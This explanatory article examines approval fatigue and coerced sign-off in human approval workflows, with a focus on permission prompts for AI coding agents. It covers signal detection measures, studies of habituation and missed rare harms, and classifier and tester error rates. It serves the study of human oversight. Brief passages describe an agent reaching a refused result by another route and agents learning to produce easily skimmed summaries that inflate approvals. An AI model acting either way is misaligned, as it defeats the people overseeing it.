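# Approval fatigue and coerced sign-off: how to detect when a human approval is not a real decision

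## What an approval is meant to show, and two ways it can fail

In an authorization workflow, an action proceeds only after a named person, the approver, has approved it. Organisations use such workflows for actions that are costly or hard to undo, such as releasing a large payment or changing a live computer system. Software developers now encounter them constantly, because AI agents (programs in which a language model carries out a task by running commands, editing files and calling other software) often pause for approval before acting. The purpose is to have a person judge each request before it takes effect. It is seldom possible to tell from the record whether the approver did so, because an approver who has stopped reading the requests and one acting under threat both leave the same entry, "approved".

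### From request to record

An approval workflow starts with a request. The approver sees some information about it and makes a decision, and the system then carries out the action or drops it and keeps a record. To release a payment, for example, a clerk enters a payee, an account number and an amount, and the payment system holds the transfer. A manager opens a screen with those details, perhaps with the invoice attached, and releases the payment or rejects it. If the manager releases it, the bank moves the money, and the system stores the manager's name, the time and the outcome.

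A permission prompt, a request to allow one specific action while software or an AI agent is working, fits the same sequence into a few seconds. The documentation for Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, shows a typical prompt with a short description ("Run the test suite"), the command itself (`npm test`) and a notice that the command requires approval. The user can approve the command, approve it and not be asked again about commands of this kind, approve it and switch to a mode in which an automatic classifier reviews actions instead, or refuse. The first three options let the command run, and the second and third also take the user out of later decisions.

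Someone has to decide in advance which actions need approval. In Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, an approval policy determines this. A sandbox limits where the agent can write and whether it can reach the network, and the policy makes the agent ask before it leaves the sandbox or runs a command outside a trusted set.

Many prompts are weakest at the information step. Most approval prompts in commercial agents show a raw command on a single line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), which calls this the shallowest presentation in use. A command is a poor guide to its effects. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files and found that uninformative prompts played a part in 31 of them. One example is `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains. Sometimes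 no amount of detail about the command would help, because the information needed to judge an action may lie outside that action, as *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out. For example, sending a file to a colleague may be harmless or a serious leak, depending on what the agent copied into it earlier.

The same gap between what people intend and what the system does occurs in payments. In August 2020 Citibank meant to pay $7.8 million in interest to the lenders of its client Revlon, but the transfer paid off loans years before they were due. The mistake would have cost the bank $500 million if a district court's ruling had stood, as Dickinson Law (2022) recounts in *“Bank Error in Your Favor” Only Works in Monopoly*.

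A detailed log of approvals may not show whether the user read the approval requests. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes how Codex can export logs of the user's prompts, the approval decisions and the results of each tool the agent ran. An investigator can use these to compare what the user asked for, what the user allowed and what happened next. Auditors have long known the same problem from paper sign-offs. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which regulates auditors in the United States, warned them in *Staff Audit Practice Alert No. 11* (2013) that verifying a signature on a review "provides little or no evidence by itself about the control's effectiveness".

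### Reviewed, and free to refuse

An approval counts as a decision only if the approver examined the request and was free to refuse it. Either condition can fail without the other.

| | Free to refuse | Not free to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed | A real decision, though possibly a mistaken one | Coerced sign-off by a person who may see exactly what is wrong |
| Not reviewed | Approval fatigue, or plain haste | A threatened approver who does not look, or who had stopped looking before the threat came |

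Approval fatigue is the decline in real review that comes with repeated approval requests. A coerced sign-off is an approval given because of a threat that leaves the approver no acceptable alternative. As the bottom right cell shows, finding one failure does not rule out the other. For example, a criminal can still threaten a manager who has spent months approving payments without really reviewing them.

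Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, give a longer list of what a person overseeing an AI system needs in order to reduce risk: causal power (the person can change what happens), epistemic access (the person knows enough about the situation), self-control (the person can choose a course and follow through with it) and fitting intentions (the person wants to do the job properly). Reviewing is roughly how an approver gets epistemic access, and freedom to refuse covers causal power and much of self-control. But Sterz and colleagues treat mind-wandering during a dull task as a loss of self-control, whereas the table puts it under "not reviewed". The table's division is more useful for detection because mind-wandering and threats leave such different traces.

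The table does not capture their fourth condition. A bribed manager may read every line of a fraudulent payment, be entirely free to reject it, and still release it. That approval belongs in the top left cell because it is a real decision, even though the manager is dishonest. Methods for detecting fatigue or coercion would not necessarily catch it.

Freedom to refuse also requires that saying no has an effect. Sterz and colleagues use the term "pseudo-options" for controls that only seem to make a difference, such as a broken stop button. AI agents produce a subtler version, in which the user refuses a command but the agent may still reach the same result another way. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which draws on interviews and a survey of software practitioners, raises the question of what a denial means in that case.

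In some workflows, approval takes one click while rejection takes several steps or a written justification. The University of Kent's *Is a Human in the Loop Enough?* criticises this design for encouraging one outcome. Approvers can still refuse with extra effort, so the design belongs with the causes of poor review more than with coercion. The distinction is not always clear, though, because an approver who has to argue with a superior over every rejection may be risking their job.

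### Measuring how well an approver decides

Review is a matter of degree, because people read with more or less care. The usual way to measure this is signal detection theory, a framework from psychology that describes how someone tells a signal from background noise. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose it for people who must spot errors in AI output, and *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) likewise treats monitoring AI as a signal detection task. An approver does the same kind of task, with harmful requests as the signal.

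Two proportions describe the outcome. The catch rate, written H, is the share of harmful requests that the approver refuses. The false alarm rate, written F, is the share of harmless requests that the approver refuses. Neither means much alone, because an approver who refuses everything has a perfect catch rate.

In the theory, each request gives the approver some amount of evidence that it is harmful. Harmful requests usually give more evidence than harmless ones, but the two groups overlap. In the model, each group forms a bell curve of the same width. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves, so it measures how well the approver can tell harmful requests from harmless ones. The approver refuses when the evidence passes a threshold, and the criterion, c, is the position of that threshold.

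Both follow from H and F through the function z, which turns a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve. It gives the number of standard deviations above or below the average at which that proportion of the curve lies to the left. Half the curve lies below the average, so z(0.5) is 0; about 84% lies below one standard deviation above it, so z(0.84) is about 1; and z(0.02) is about −2. A teaching handout from the University of Birmingham gives the standard formula for sensitivity in yes-or-no tasks, and the criterion has a companion formula:

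d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

A criterion of 0 puts the threshold midway between the curves. A positive one means that the approver leans towards approving.

Here is an invented example. Of 1,000 requests, 10 are harmful. An approver handles them once when fresh and once when tired.

| | Fresh | Tired |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused (of 10) | 6 | 1 |
| Harmless requests refused (of 990) | 20 | 1 |
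| Catch rate H | 60% | 10% |
| False alarm rate F | 2.0% | 0.1% |
| Sensitivity d′ | about 2.3 | about 1.8 |
| Criterion c | about 0.9 | about 2.2 |
| Approval rate | 97.4% | 99.8% |
| Correct decisions | 97.6% | 99.0% |

For the fresh approver, z(H) is about 0.25 and z(F) is about −2.05, which gives a d′ of 2.3 and a c of 0.9. For the tired approver, z(H) is about −1.28 and z(F) is about −3.09.

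The catch rate has collapsed, while the approval rate has moved by only 2.4 percentage points, which a manager could easily attribute to a quiet month. The share of correct decisions is misleading because it rises even as the approver misses more harmful requests. Harmful requests are so rare here that the tired approver gains more correct decisions by no longer refusing harmless requests than they lose by missing harmful ones. Someone who approved all 1,000 requests unread would also score 99.0%. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues more generally that studies of AI-assisted decisions report accuracy and how often people agree with the system, and that these figures can hide a shift in the evidence people demand.

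The formulas also show that the change in criterion did more damage than the loss of sensitivity. Moving the criterion alone from 0.9 to 2.2 would have cut the catch rate to about 15%, whereas the drop in sensitivity alone would have left it at about 50%. So this approver has become slightly worse at recognising bad requests and much less willing to refuse them. This affects the choice of remedy, because clearer information on the screen mainly improves sensitivity.

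Even in an invented case, these figures should be treated with some caution, because the tired approver's numbers rest on two refusals. Catching one more harmful request would raise d′ to about 2.2, almost the fresh value, while c would stay near 2.0. The shift in criterion is therefore the more reliable finding. A real organisation cannot calculate H at all, because nobody has labelled the ten harmful requests.

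Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports both error rates for the classifier that can review actions in place of the user in Claude Code. The first stage alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. A slower second stage re-examines whatever the first has flagged, and with both running, false alarms fell to 0.4% but misses rose to 17%. By the formulas above, d′ rose from about 2.9 to 3.6 and c from about −0.1 to 0.8. The full system is better at telling dangerous actions from harmless ones, but it misses more dangerous actions because it also requires more evidence before blocking. The miss rates are rough because the dangerous set held only 52 actions. For the human users whom the classifier replaces, Anthropic gives only an approval rate of 93%, which could come from careful people reviewing mostly harmless commands or from people who hardly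 look.

### One approval, one approver, one workflow

Detection can aim at three different levels, and evidence that serves at one may be useless at another.

An investigator looking at a single approval wants to know whether the approver examined the request and was free to refuse it. A catch rate can't be calculated from one decision, so the investigator has to rely on evidence about that occasion, such as how long the screen was open or what the approver reports afterwards.

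Over months, one approver makes hundreds or thousands of decisions, enough to reveal patterns such as refusals becoming rare or decisions getting faster. Sensitivity and criterion are also measured across many decisions. However, these patterns can't identify individual bad approvals. For example, a catch rate of 10% means that nine in ten harmful requests went through, but it doesn't show which ones.

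A workflow can fail even when every approver does well, for instance when the prompt leaves out the decisive fact or the agent finds a way around a refusal. It can also succeed despite a weak approver if a later check stops the harm. A workflow that has never let a harmful payment through may never have received one, so a clean history is poor evidence that it works. The PCAOB reminds auditors that they must test a control directly and may not infer that it works because they found no errors in the accounts.

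Fatigue and coercion call for different detectors, partly because fatigue builds over many requests, while coercion may affect only one approval in a career. An approver's history is therefore the natural place to look for fatigue, but it can easily miss coercion. Suppose someone forces the fresh approver in the example to pass one of the six harmful requests they would have refused. The approval rate rises from 97.4% to 97.5%, and the catch rate falls from 60% to 50%. Both changes could easily be due to chance, so statistics on the approver would not reveal the coercion, even though the forced approval could be the most harmful of the thousand decisions.

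The two failures also differ in what the approver knows. A tired approver may not realise they have stopped reviewing properly, and may sincerely say that they check everything. Training might help somewhat, since Sterz and colleagues suggest that people can learn to recognise earlier when they are becoming inattentive. A coerced approver knows that the decision was not their own. They may have read the request carefully, and the threat that made them approve may also keep them from reporting it. A detector for fatigue therefore has to find something the approver may be unaware of, while a detector for coercion has to either give the approver a safe way to reveal what they know or work without their help.

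## How repeated requests wear down review

The tired approver in the earlier example let nine of ten harmful requests through, and several different processes could explain why. The prompt may have become so familiar that they no longer take it in. Psychologists call this habituation, a weakening response to a repeated stimulus that has no consequence. Harmful requests may be so rare that the approver has stopped expecting any. There may be too many requests to read. Or the approver may have learned to trust the person or program sending the requests.

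All four causes probably act together on a normal working day, but it is still useful to separate them because each would need a different fix to restore review.

| Cause | What happens to the approver | What should restore review |
|---|---|---|
| Habituation | Stops taking in a prompt that always looks the same | A changed appearance, or a rest from the prompts |
| Rarity of harm | Wants more evidence before refusing | A larger share of harmful requests among those they see |
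| Workload | Has too little time or attention for each request | Fewer requests |
| Trust | Checks less because past requests were fine | A visible mistake, or an unfamiliar requester |

### The same warning again

The usual explanation of habituation is that the brain forms a model of something it has seen and automatically compares what it sees later with that model. The response weakens when the two match and recovers when they differ. A warning that keeps changing its appearance should therefore hold attention longer than one that always looks the same, and a break from the warnings should restore some attention.

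Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015), in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, compared ordinary computer security warnings with "polymorphic" ones, which look different each time. They measured brain activity with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) and, in a second experiment, recorded mouse movements. On both measures, people habituated much less to the changing warnings. Earlier research had mostly inferred habituation from people ignoring warnings, as *From Warning to Wallpaper* (Anderson, Vance and colleagues, 2016) points out, but people can ignore a warning for many other reasons.

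Vance, Kirwan and colleagues (2017), in *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs*, tested whether the novelty of changing warnings lasts beyond a single session. They scanned the brains of 15 people and tracked their eye movements once a day for five days. Each day the participants saw 20 warnings that never changed and 20 that did, four times each, mixed in with pictures of ordinary software. Attention dropped sharply at the second showing and kept falling through the week, though it partly recovered between days. It fell less for the changing warnings. The researchers also showed some new pictures every day. General tiredness would dull the response to these too, so comparing them with the repeated images isolated the effect of repetition.

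People who look less at a warning may still obey it, so *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) reported the five-day scans together with a field experiment on behaviour. Each weekday for three weeks, 102 students installed three unfamiliar apps on their own Android phones from an app store the researchers had built, and ranked them. Before each installation, the store listed the permissions the app wanted. The researchers had told the students to reject any app that asked to charge their credit card, delete their photos, record from the microphone at any time or sell their browsing data, and had checked with a quiz that they knew this list.

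At the start, students rejected 87% of the apps with forbidden permissions. After three weeks, those who always saw the same design rejected 55%, while those who saw a changing design rejected 76%.

This is good evidence for habituation because the study's design makes two other causes, rare harm and overload, unlikely. About 37% of the warnings listed a forbidden permission, so harm was not rare. Students saw fewer than five warnings a day on average, so they were unlikely to be overloaded. Changing the warnings' appearance prevented about two thirds of the decline (21 of 32 percentage points). The rest may be habituation that a new design can't prevent, or the students may have learned that nothing bad happened when they ignored a warning. Two limitations are that the students were earning course credit and that 32 of the original 134 dropped out early.

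Permission prompts for AI agents resemble warnings whose design doesn't change, because the frame and buttons stay the same while the one line that matters changes. Vance and colleagues cite an online experiment by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues that tested a similar situation. After seeing the same dialog box many times in quick succession, only 14% of users immediately noticed that its text had changed.

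### When harm is rare

An approver who looks carefully at every request can still miss more of the harmful ones when harmful requests are rare. *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) reports the original experiment on this effect, in which participants looked for a tool among overlapping, semi-transparent photographs. They missed 7% of the tools when half the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. They were also much quicker to answer that there was no tool when tools were rare.

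Later experiments mostly agree that the criterion changes when targets are rare. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications, each between searches for rare targets (1% to 30% of displays) and searches for targets that appeared about half the time. Rarity raised the criterion by 1.8 standard deviations, a very large effect, but did not reliably change sensitivity. The true criterion shift is probably smaller, because smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, which can happen when unimpressive results stay unpublished. Caruso and colleagues also could not get usable data for more than half of the eligible comparisons.

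Such a shift need not be carelessness. In signal detection theory, an approver who wants as few wrong decisions as possible, and counts every mistake the same, should set the criterion at

c = ln((1 − p) / p) / d′

where p is the base rate, the share of requests that are harmful, and ln is the natural logarithm. For the fresh approver in the earlier example, p was 1% and d′ was about 2.3, which gives a criterion of 2.0. That approver would catch only about 20% of the harmful requests and would still be making the fewest possible mistakes.

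The best criterion changes when one kind of mistake does more harm than the other. To account for this, one multiplies (1 − p)/p by the harm of a needless refusal divided by the harm of a missed harmful request. If a miss is 99 times as harmful, the best criterion is 0. The approver then catches about 87% of harmful requests and refuses about one harmless request in eight. Few workplaces would put up with that many refusals. An approver who hears complaints about every needless refusal, and never sees the harm from a bad approval, has good reason to drift towards the higher criterion.

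Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when participants learned after every answer whether they had been right. When targets are rare, that feedback mostly confirms that there was nothing to find. In some categorization tasks, people who get no feedback shift the other way and start counting milder cases as targets. Approvers are somewhere in between, because nobody grades their decisions, but after nearly every approval they can see that nothing went wrong.

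Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) offer a rival account of why people miss rare targets. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, they asked 60 people about their attention while they searched for targets that appeared in 10% or 50% of displays, and attributed most misses of rare targets to mind wandering. The two accounts can be hard to tell apart. Suppose the fresh approver, who catches 60% of harmful requests and refuses 2% of harmless ones, starts approving every second request unread. The catch rate falls to 30% and the false alarm rate to 1%. By the formulas given earlier, the criterion rises from about 0.9 to 1.4 and sensitivity falls from about 2.3 to 1.8. An analyst would report a higher threshold, even though the approver still applies the old one to every request they read.

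Targets in search experiments are usually far more common than harmful requests are in most approval workflows. One data set, from a game in which players screen luggage for 78 illegal items, comes closer to the rates in those workflows. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time and only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. The rarest items may also have been the hardest to see, which would explain some of the gap.

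The effect of rarity is hard to counteract. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* recounts that Wolfe's group tried seven changes to the task, including slower responses and pairs of searchers. The only one that helped was adding short bursts in which targets were common and participants got feedback. These bursts also increased false alarms, as one would expect if they made participants more willing to report a target but no better at distinguishing targets from non-targets. Redesigning the prompt should therefore do little to offset rarity, and sending fewer requests should help only if harmful ones make up a larger share of those that remain.

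### Too many requests

Hospitals have studied workload for longer than software companies have, because medical record systems interrupt clinicians with alerts about drug interactions and overdue tests. A clinician who overrides an alert carries on as planned instead of acting on it, so overriding an alert without reading it is like approving a request without reading it.

Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, analysed three and a half years of records from 112 clinicians in and around New York, who had received about 1.27 million reminders about recommended care and 326,000 drug alerts. The researchers wanted to distinguish between two explanations for alert fatigue. One is cognitive overload, where clinicians have too much information and too little time to pick out what matters. The other is desensitisation,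 a process close to habituation, where clinicians respond less and less to an alert the longer they have been receiving it.

The results supported the overload explanation, but the number of interruptions in a visit and how many of them were repeats mattered more than how busy the clinician was overall. For each additional reminder per patient visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder. If that effect compounds, three additional reminders cut acceptance by about two thirds. Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of repeats, defined as the same alert about the same patient in the same year. Clinicians who saw more patients or had more visits did not accept fewer alerts.

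Repeats also tended to get the same answer as before. Clinicians overrode 99.9% of the later drug alerts in a series when they had overridden the first, compared with 58.4% when they had accepted it. Many of those repeated overrides must have been sensible, since the patient and the drug were often the same. A developer who approves the same test command for the fortieth time is in a similar position. The risk is that the request has changed in a way the old answer doesn't cover.

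Ancker and colleagues followed six newly introduced reminders and found no sign of desensitisation. Acceptance peaked early and then fell for only one of them, a reminder about flu vaccination for older patients, and the season probably explains that fall.

This result and the warning experiments can both be true, though they seem to conflict. In the brain scans, attention dropped at the second showing. Ancker and colleagues measured acceptance month by month, and a typical clinician received several hundred reminders a month, so any early drop could have happened before the first data point. A new reminder also arrived in the same format as thousands of older ones, in a system the clinics had used since 2003, so it may have had little novelty to begin with. The evidence within medicine is also mixed. Ancker and colleagues cite an earlier trial in which doctors' response rate to alerts about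 recruiting patients for research fell from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks.

The association with workload may not be causal, because nobody assigned clinicians to receive more or fewer alerts. Sicker patients trigger more alerts, and they may also give a doctor more good reasons to override them. Ancker and colleagues could not tell justified overrides from careless ones. They also found the opposite pattern in one result, where clinicians who received more drug alerts per visit accepted more reminders. They suspected that an unmeasured difference between patients explained this.

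Cutting the number of alerts and measuring the effect would give better evidence. Ancker and colleagues mention one hospital where pharmacists overrode 93% of alerts before the hospital removed irrelevant ones and 86% afterwards. This drop may not mean that pharmacists paid more attention, because removing alerts that people nearly always override lowers the average override rate even if nobody reads the remaining alerts more carefully.

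The timing of requests can matter as much as their number. *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, based on interviews, describes clinicians who quickly dismiss alerts that appear when they open a patient's chart, because they opened it to do something else. Permission prompts also interrupt a task the user wants to finish, and approving is the quickest way back to it.

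### Trust in whoever is asking

An approver may also check less because the requester has been right so often. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, connect this with automation bias and complacency, two older findings about people who supervise machines. Automation bias is accepting a system's suggestion even when it is wrong, and complacency is monitoring a system less because it normally works. The paper also cites evidence that experienced developers treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests.

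Approvers may check less because they trust the requester or because harmful requests are rare. These causes are easy to confuse, since a requester with a good record also rarely makes harmful requests. A company could tell them apart by replacing its familiar coding agent with an unknown one that makes mistakes equally rarely. Approvers who had relied on trust would probably start checking again, while those who had simply come to expect harmless requests would probably carry on much as before, at least until their expectations changed.

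The evidence here is thinner than for the other three causes. Mitchell and colleagues' position paper draws on earlier research and developers' own accounts, and they did not run an experiment that varied only the agent's record. They also claim that, over the longer term, people who leave work to an agent lose practice at it and so become worse at judging what the agent does. This effect is distinct from trust. In signal detection terms, it would lower sensitivity, which neither a new design nor a week's holiday would restore.

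### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) contains the most direct evidence so far on permission prompts. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment made for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text was different, so nothing dangerous could run.

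The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 of 1,053 cases, or 13.6%, with a margin of error of about two percentage points either way for a sample that size. Their refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic also ran the same commands through Claude Code's automatic classifier, which blocked 937 of them, or 89%. The overlap between the two is worth working out:

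| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Testers caught 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier allowed. They did no better on these than on the dangerous commands it blocked, and probably did worse.

The testers' low catch rate early in a session is at least as important as its later fall. About 83% of the dangerous commands got through near the start, before the testers had seen many prompts. Fatigue within the session can explain at most the 12-point drop that followed, so something else must explain the low starting rate. The testers may have brought habits from years of similar prompts, failed to understand the commands, trusted the agent, or cared little about files that weren't theirs. The study can't separate these causes, because the dangerous prompt looked like all the others, was the only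 one in the session, arrived among many harmless requests, and came from a familiar kind of tool.

Real users might do better or worse than 13.6%, because the test setting was artificial. Testers had no project of their own to lose, and they may have assumed that a test environment was safe to damage. But people who know they are being evaluated often take more care than usual.

Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the outcome. It provided both the product and the account of the test, and it published the study when it was making the classifier the default. The article gives neither the full list of commands nor the size of the early and late groups. The developer and writer Simon Willison (2026), commenting on *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepted that confirmation fatigue is real and noted that the classifier still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. He asked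 for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about attacks through malicious instructions, and the tester study would benefit from independent confirmation too.

The article doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless commands (their false alarm rate), so nobody can calculate their sensitivity or criterion. The closest substitute is Anthropic's statement that users refuse 3% of permission prompts in ordinary use. If the testers refused harmless prompts at a similar rate, then those late in a session refused dangerous commands (5%) hardly more often than harmless ones, which would suggest that many had stopped reading altogether. But the two figures come from different people doing different work, so this is only a hint.

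The comparison between early and late is the weakest part of the study. Each tester saw one dangerous command, so the 17% and the 5% come from different people. Anthropic does not say whether it randomized the timing of the swap. If it didn't, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have differed from the start, for instance by clicking faster and so getting through more prompts.

The published drop in the catch rate from 17% to 5% could occur without any tester becoming tired. Suppose careful testers always catch 25% of dangerous commands and quick testers always catch 5%. If 60% of the early group are careful, that group catches 17%. If only quick testers reach 50 prompts, the late group catches 5%.

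The missing group sizes add to the doubt. If the late group had 60 people, 5% would be three refusals, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 14%. The overall average of 13.6% implies that the late group had at most about 300 people, assuming testers in the middle of a session did no better than those at the start.

Such differences probably don't explain the whole decline, because the students in the app-store experiment also got worse over three weeks, and the researchers followed the same people throughout. But designers should not use the drop from 17% to 5% in calculations as if it were a measured fatigue curve. To measure one, an experimenter would have to randomly assign each tester to meet the dangerous command at, for example, the fifth or the sixtieth prompt, and count those who drop out before reaching it.

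In ordinary use of Claude Code, users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes before starting work. Plans come up less often, look different and contain more that a user might want to change, so any of these differences could contribute to the gap. Users also often reject a plan simply because they don't like it. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have either switched off permission checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. Studies of the remaining prompts therefore cover only the users who still put up with them.

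### Why more review can catch less

If every request costs some attention, sending a person more requests could make a workflow less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, turned this idea into a simple model. An automatic guard scores each action that an AI agent proposes. It lets the low-risk ones run and sends the others to a human reviewer, whose reliability r is the chance that they catch a dangerous action. Reliability depends on the load, the number of requests the reviewer has handled so far:

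r = max(r_min, 1 − slope × max(0, load − capacity))

The reviewer catches everything until the number of requests exceeds the capacity. Each further request lowers reliability by a fixed amount, the slope, until reliability reaches the floor, r_min. With a capacity of 25, a slope of 0.02 and a floor of 0.2, reliability is still 1 at the 25th request. It falls to 1 − 0.02 × 10 = 0.8 at the 35th and 0.5 at the 50th, then reaches 0.2 at the 65th and stays there.

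In an invented example, 100 requests arrive in a day, including 10 harmful ones spread evenly through it. If the reviewer sees all 100, they catch about 56% of the harmful ones on average, and about 4.4 get through. If a guard sends the reviewer only 40 requests, including 9 of the 10 harmful ones, the reviewer catches 94% of those 9 on average. About 1.5 harmful requests then get through, counting the one the guard didn't send and the 0.5 the reviewer misses on average.

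| What the reviewer sees | Requests reviewed | Harmful ones among them | Harmful requests that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 100 | 10 | 4.4 |
| Selection by a good guard | 40 | 9 | 1.5 |
| Selection by a mediocre guard | 40 | 6 | 4.4 |
| Selection at random | 40 | 4 | 6.2 |

Whether it helps to send the reviewer fewer requests depends as much on the guard as on the reviewer's fatigue. The good guard held back 60 requests, only one of them harmful, which left the reviewer more attention for the other nine harmful requests. With a mediocre guard, the gain in attention barely makes up for the harmful requests that the reviewer never sees. Choosing requests at random is worse than sending them all, because even an exhausted reviewer catches one in five of the harmful requests they see and none of those they don't.

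Turan ran the model on 125 agent actions, chosen to include many hard cases. With a reviewer capacity of 25, the safest setting sent 64% of the actions to the reviewer, and 42% of the dangerous actions got through. When every action was sent, 57% got through. With a capacity of 50, the safest setting sent 72% of the actions, and 22% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 39% when every action was sent. Turan attributes the high failure rates to a guard that does poorly on hard cases, and draws conclusions only from the overall pattern that safety improves and then declines as the reviewer sees more actions.

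That pattern comes from a simulation with no human reviewers, and Turan says the decline follows from the assumption about how reviewers tire. The labels are also uncertain, because Turan alone decided which of the 125 actions were dangerous, and three simulated reviewers, language models playing characters with different levels of caution, agreed with one another only moderately.

The formula also leaves out some experimental findings. Load only increases, so the reviewer never recovers, whereas people in the warning studies regained some attention overnight. A reviewer who handles 25 requests a day for four days would probably do better than the formula predicts for 100 in a row. The formula also doesn't account for harmless requests that the reviewer refuses, so it can't distinguish a tired reviewer from one who has raised their criterion. And it treats every request as equally tiring,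 although Ancker and colleagues found that repeats were associated with lower acceptance.

Turan's most doubtful assumption is that a fresh reviewer catches everything. Turan acknowledges that real reviewers make mistakes from the start, and Anthropic's testers caught only about 17% early in a session. If the reviewer in the example above starts at 17% and tires along the same curve, every value of r is multiplied by 0.17. About 9.1 of the 10 harmful requests then get through when the reviewer sees every request, and about 8.6 when the reviewer sees only the good guard's selection. Reducing the load still helps, but it stops only about half a harmful request more per day, compared with almost three under Turan's assumption, because a reviewer this weak misses most harmful requests even when fresh.

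## Signs of fatigue in approval records

An organisation that wants to know whether its approvers still review requests will probably start with the approval log, because it already has one. The log shows how approvers behaved, such as how often they refused requests and how long they kept each one open, but it can't give a catch rate. Fatigue should change these measures, but so can a better requester, an easier week or a new screen layout.

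| Signal | How to compute it | Change that suggests fatigue | What else could cause the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | Approvals divided by all decisions | Rises | Better requests, or a filter that removes bad ones earlier |
| Review time relative to complexity | Time from opening to decision, compared with the request's length or risk | Falls, or stops rising with complexity | Practice, or formulaic requests |
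| Runs of approvals | Number of approvals since the last refusal | Grows far beyond what the usual refusal rate would produce | A batch of near-identical requests |
| Requests for detail | Share of requests where the approver opened the details or asked a question | Falls, above all for risky requests | A clearer summary on the first screen |
| Comments written | Comments, or words of comment, per review | Falls | Fewer faults to comment on |
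| Standing permissions | Number and breadth of rules that approve actions in advance | More and broader rules | A sandbox that makes the actions safe |

Mitchell and colleagues propose several of these signals for monitoring people who oversee AI agents. They suggest looking for review time that falls while the approval rate stays constant, or that doesn't rise as the agent's work gets more complex. They also suggest checking whether the approver disagrees with the agent less often over time, and whether the approver still asks for more information when the stakes rise. Most of these signals combine two measurements, which is sensible because a single measurement has too many possible explanations. Mitchell and colleagues don't estimate how often each signal would be wrong.

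### Approval rates and runs of approvals

A high approval rate proves poor review only when harmful requests are more common than refusals. If p is the share of requests that are harmful and R is the share that the approver refuses, the approver catches at most R/p of the harmful requests.

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, by Anthropic's count. Anthropic suggests that many of them click through by reflex, and its study of 1,053 testers does point that way, but the approval rate can't show this by itself. The harmful share of prompts in ordinary use is probably well below 3%, so users could be refusing every harmful prompt and a few harmless ones as well. By contrast, if one prompt in ten were harmful, users who refuse 3% of prompts would catch at most 30% of the harmful ones.

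A change in one person's approval rate is more informative than the rate itself, provided the requests stay similar. Even then, the log doesn't record why the person said yes. *Let the Agent Do It?* surveyed 107 software practitioners about permission requests. About 48% said they read the requests carefully, 21% said they approve by default, and 34% said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee with three hours to deliver a piece of work described reading none of the code, checking that it ran and shipping it. These are self-reports, so careless approval may be more common than the answers suggest.

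The paper concludes that repeated approval may reflect habit, tiredness or delivery pressure, and that tools should not treat it as a stable preference. Some experimental permission systems use past decisions to predict what a user would allow next, so they could base future permissions on a month of approvals the user clicked through while tired.

Developers may also use approvals to train or evaluate agents. Mitchell and colleagues warn that if tired approvers accept confident, easily skimmed summaries, training on those approvals could lead an agent to produce more such summaries. The approval rate would then rise further, and anyone reading the log might conclude that the agent had improved.

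Long runs of approvals are another possible sign. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, a study of people who review AI-written code, suggest that a second person should inspect long runs by a single reviewer. What counts as long depends on how often the reviewer normally refuses. If an approver says yes with probability a each time, independently of earlier decisions, the average number of requests until the first run of n approvals is

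(a⁻ⁿ − 1) / (1 − a)

At a 97% approval rate, a user will approve 50 requests in a row after about 120 requests on average. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes, so a run of 20 approved plans would take about 50,000 plans on average. A fixed limit of 50 would flag almost every regular user of permission prompts, while a run of 20 approved plans should already lead to a closer look. Real requests also come in batches of similar ones, which makes long runs more common than in these estimates.

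### How long a review takes

The best evidence on review time comes from judges. Utah police apply for search warrants through an electronic system that records, to the second, when an officer submits an application, when the judge first opens it and when the judge decides. *Unwarranted Warrants?* (de Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley, 2025) uses these times to study 33,465 applications from March 2017 to January 2020.

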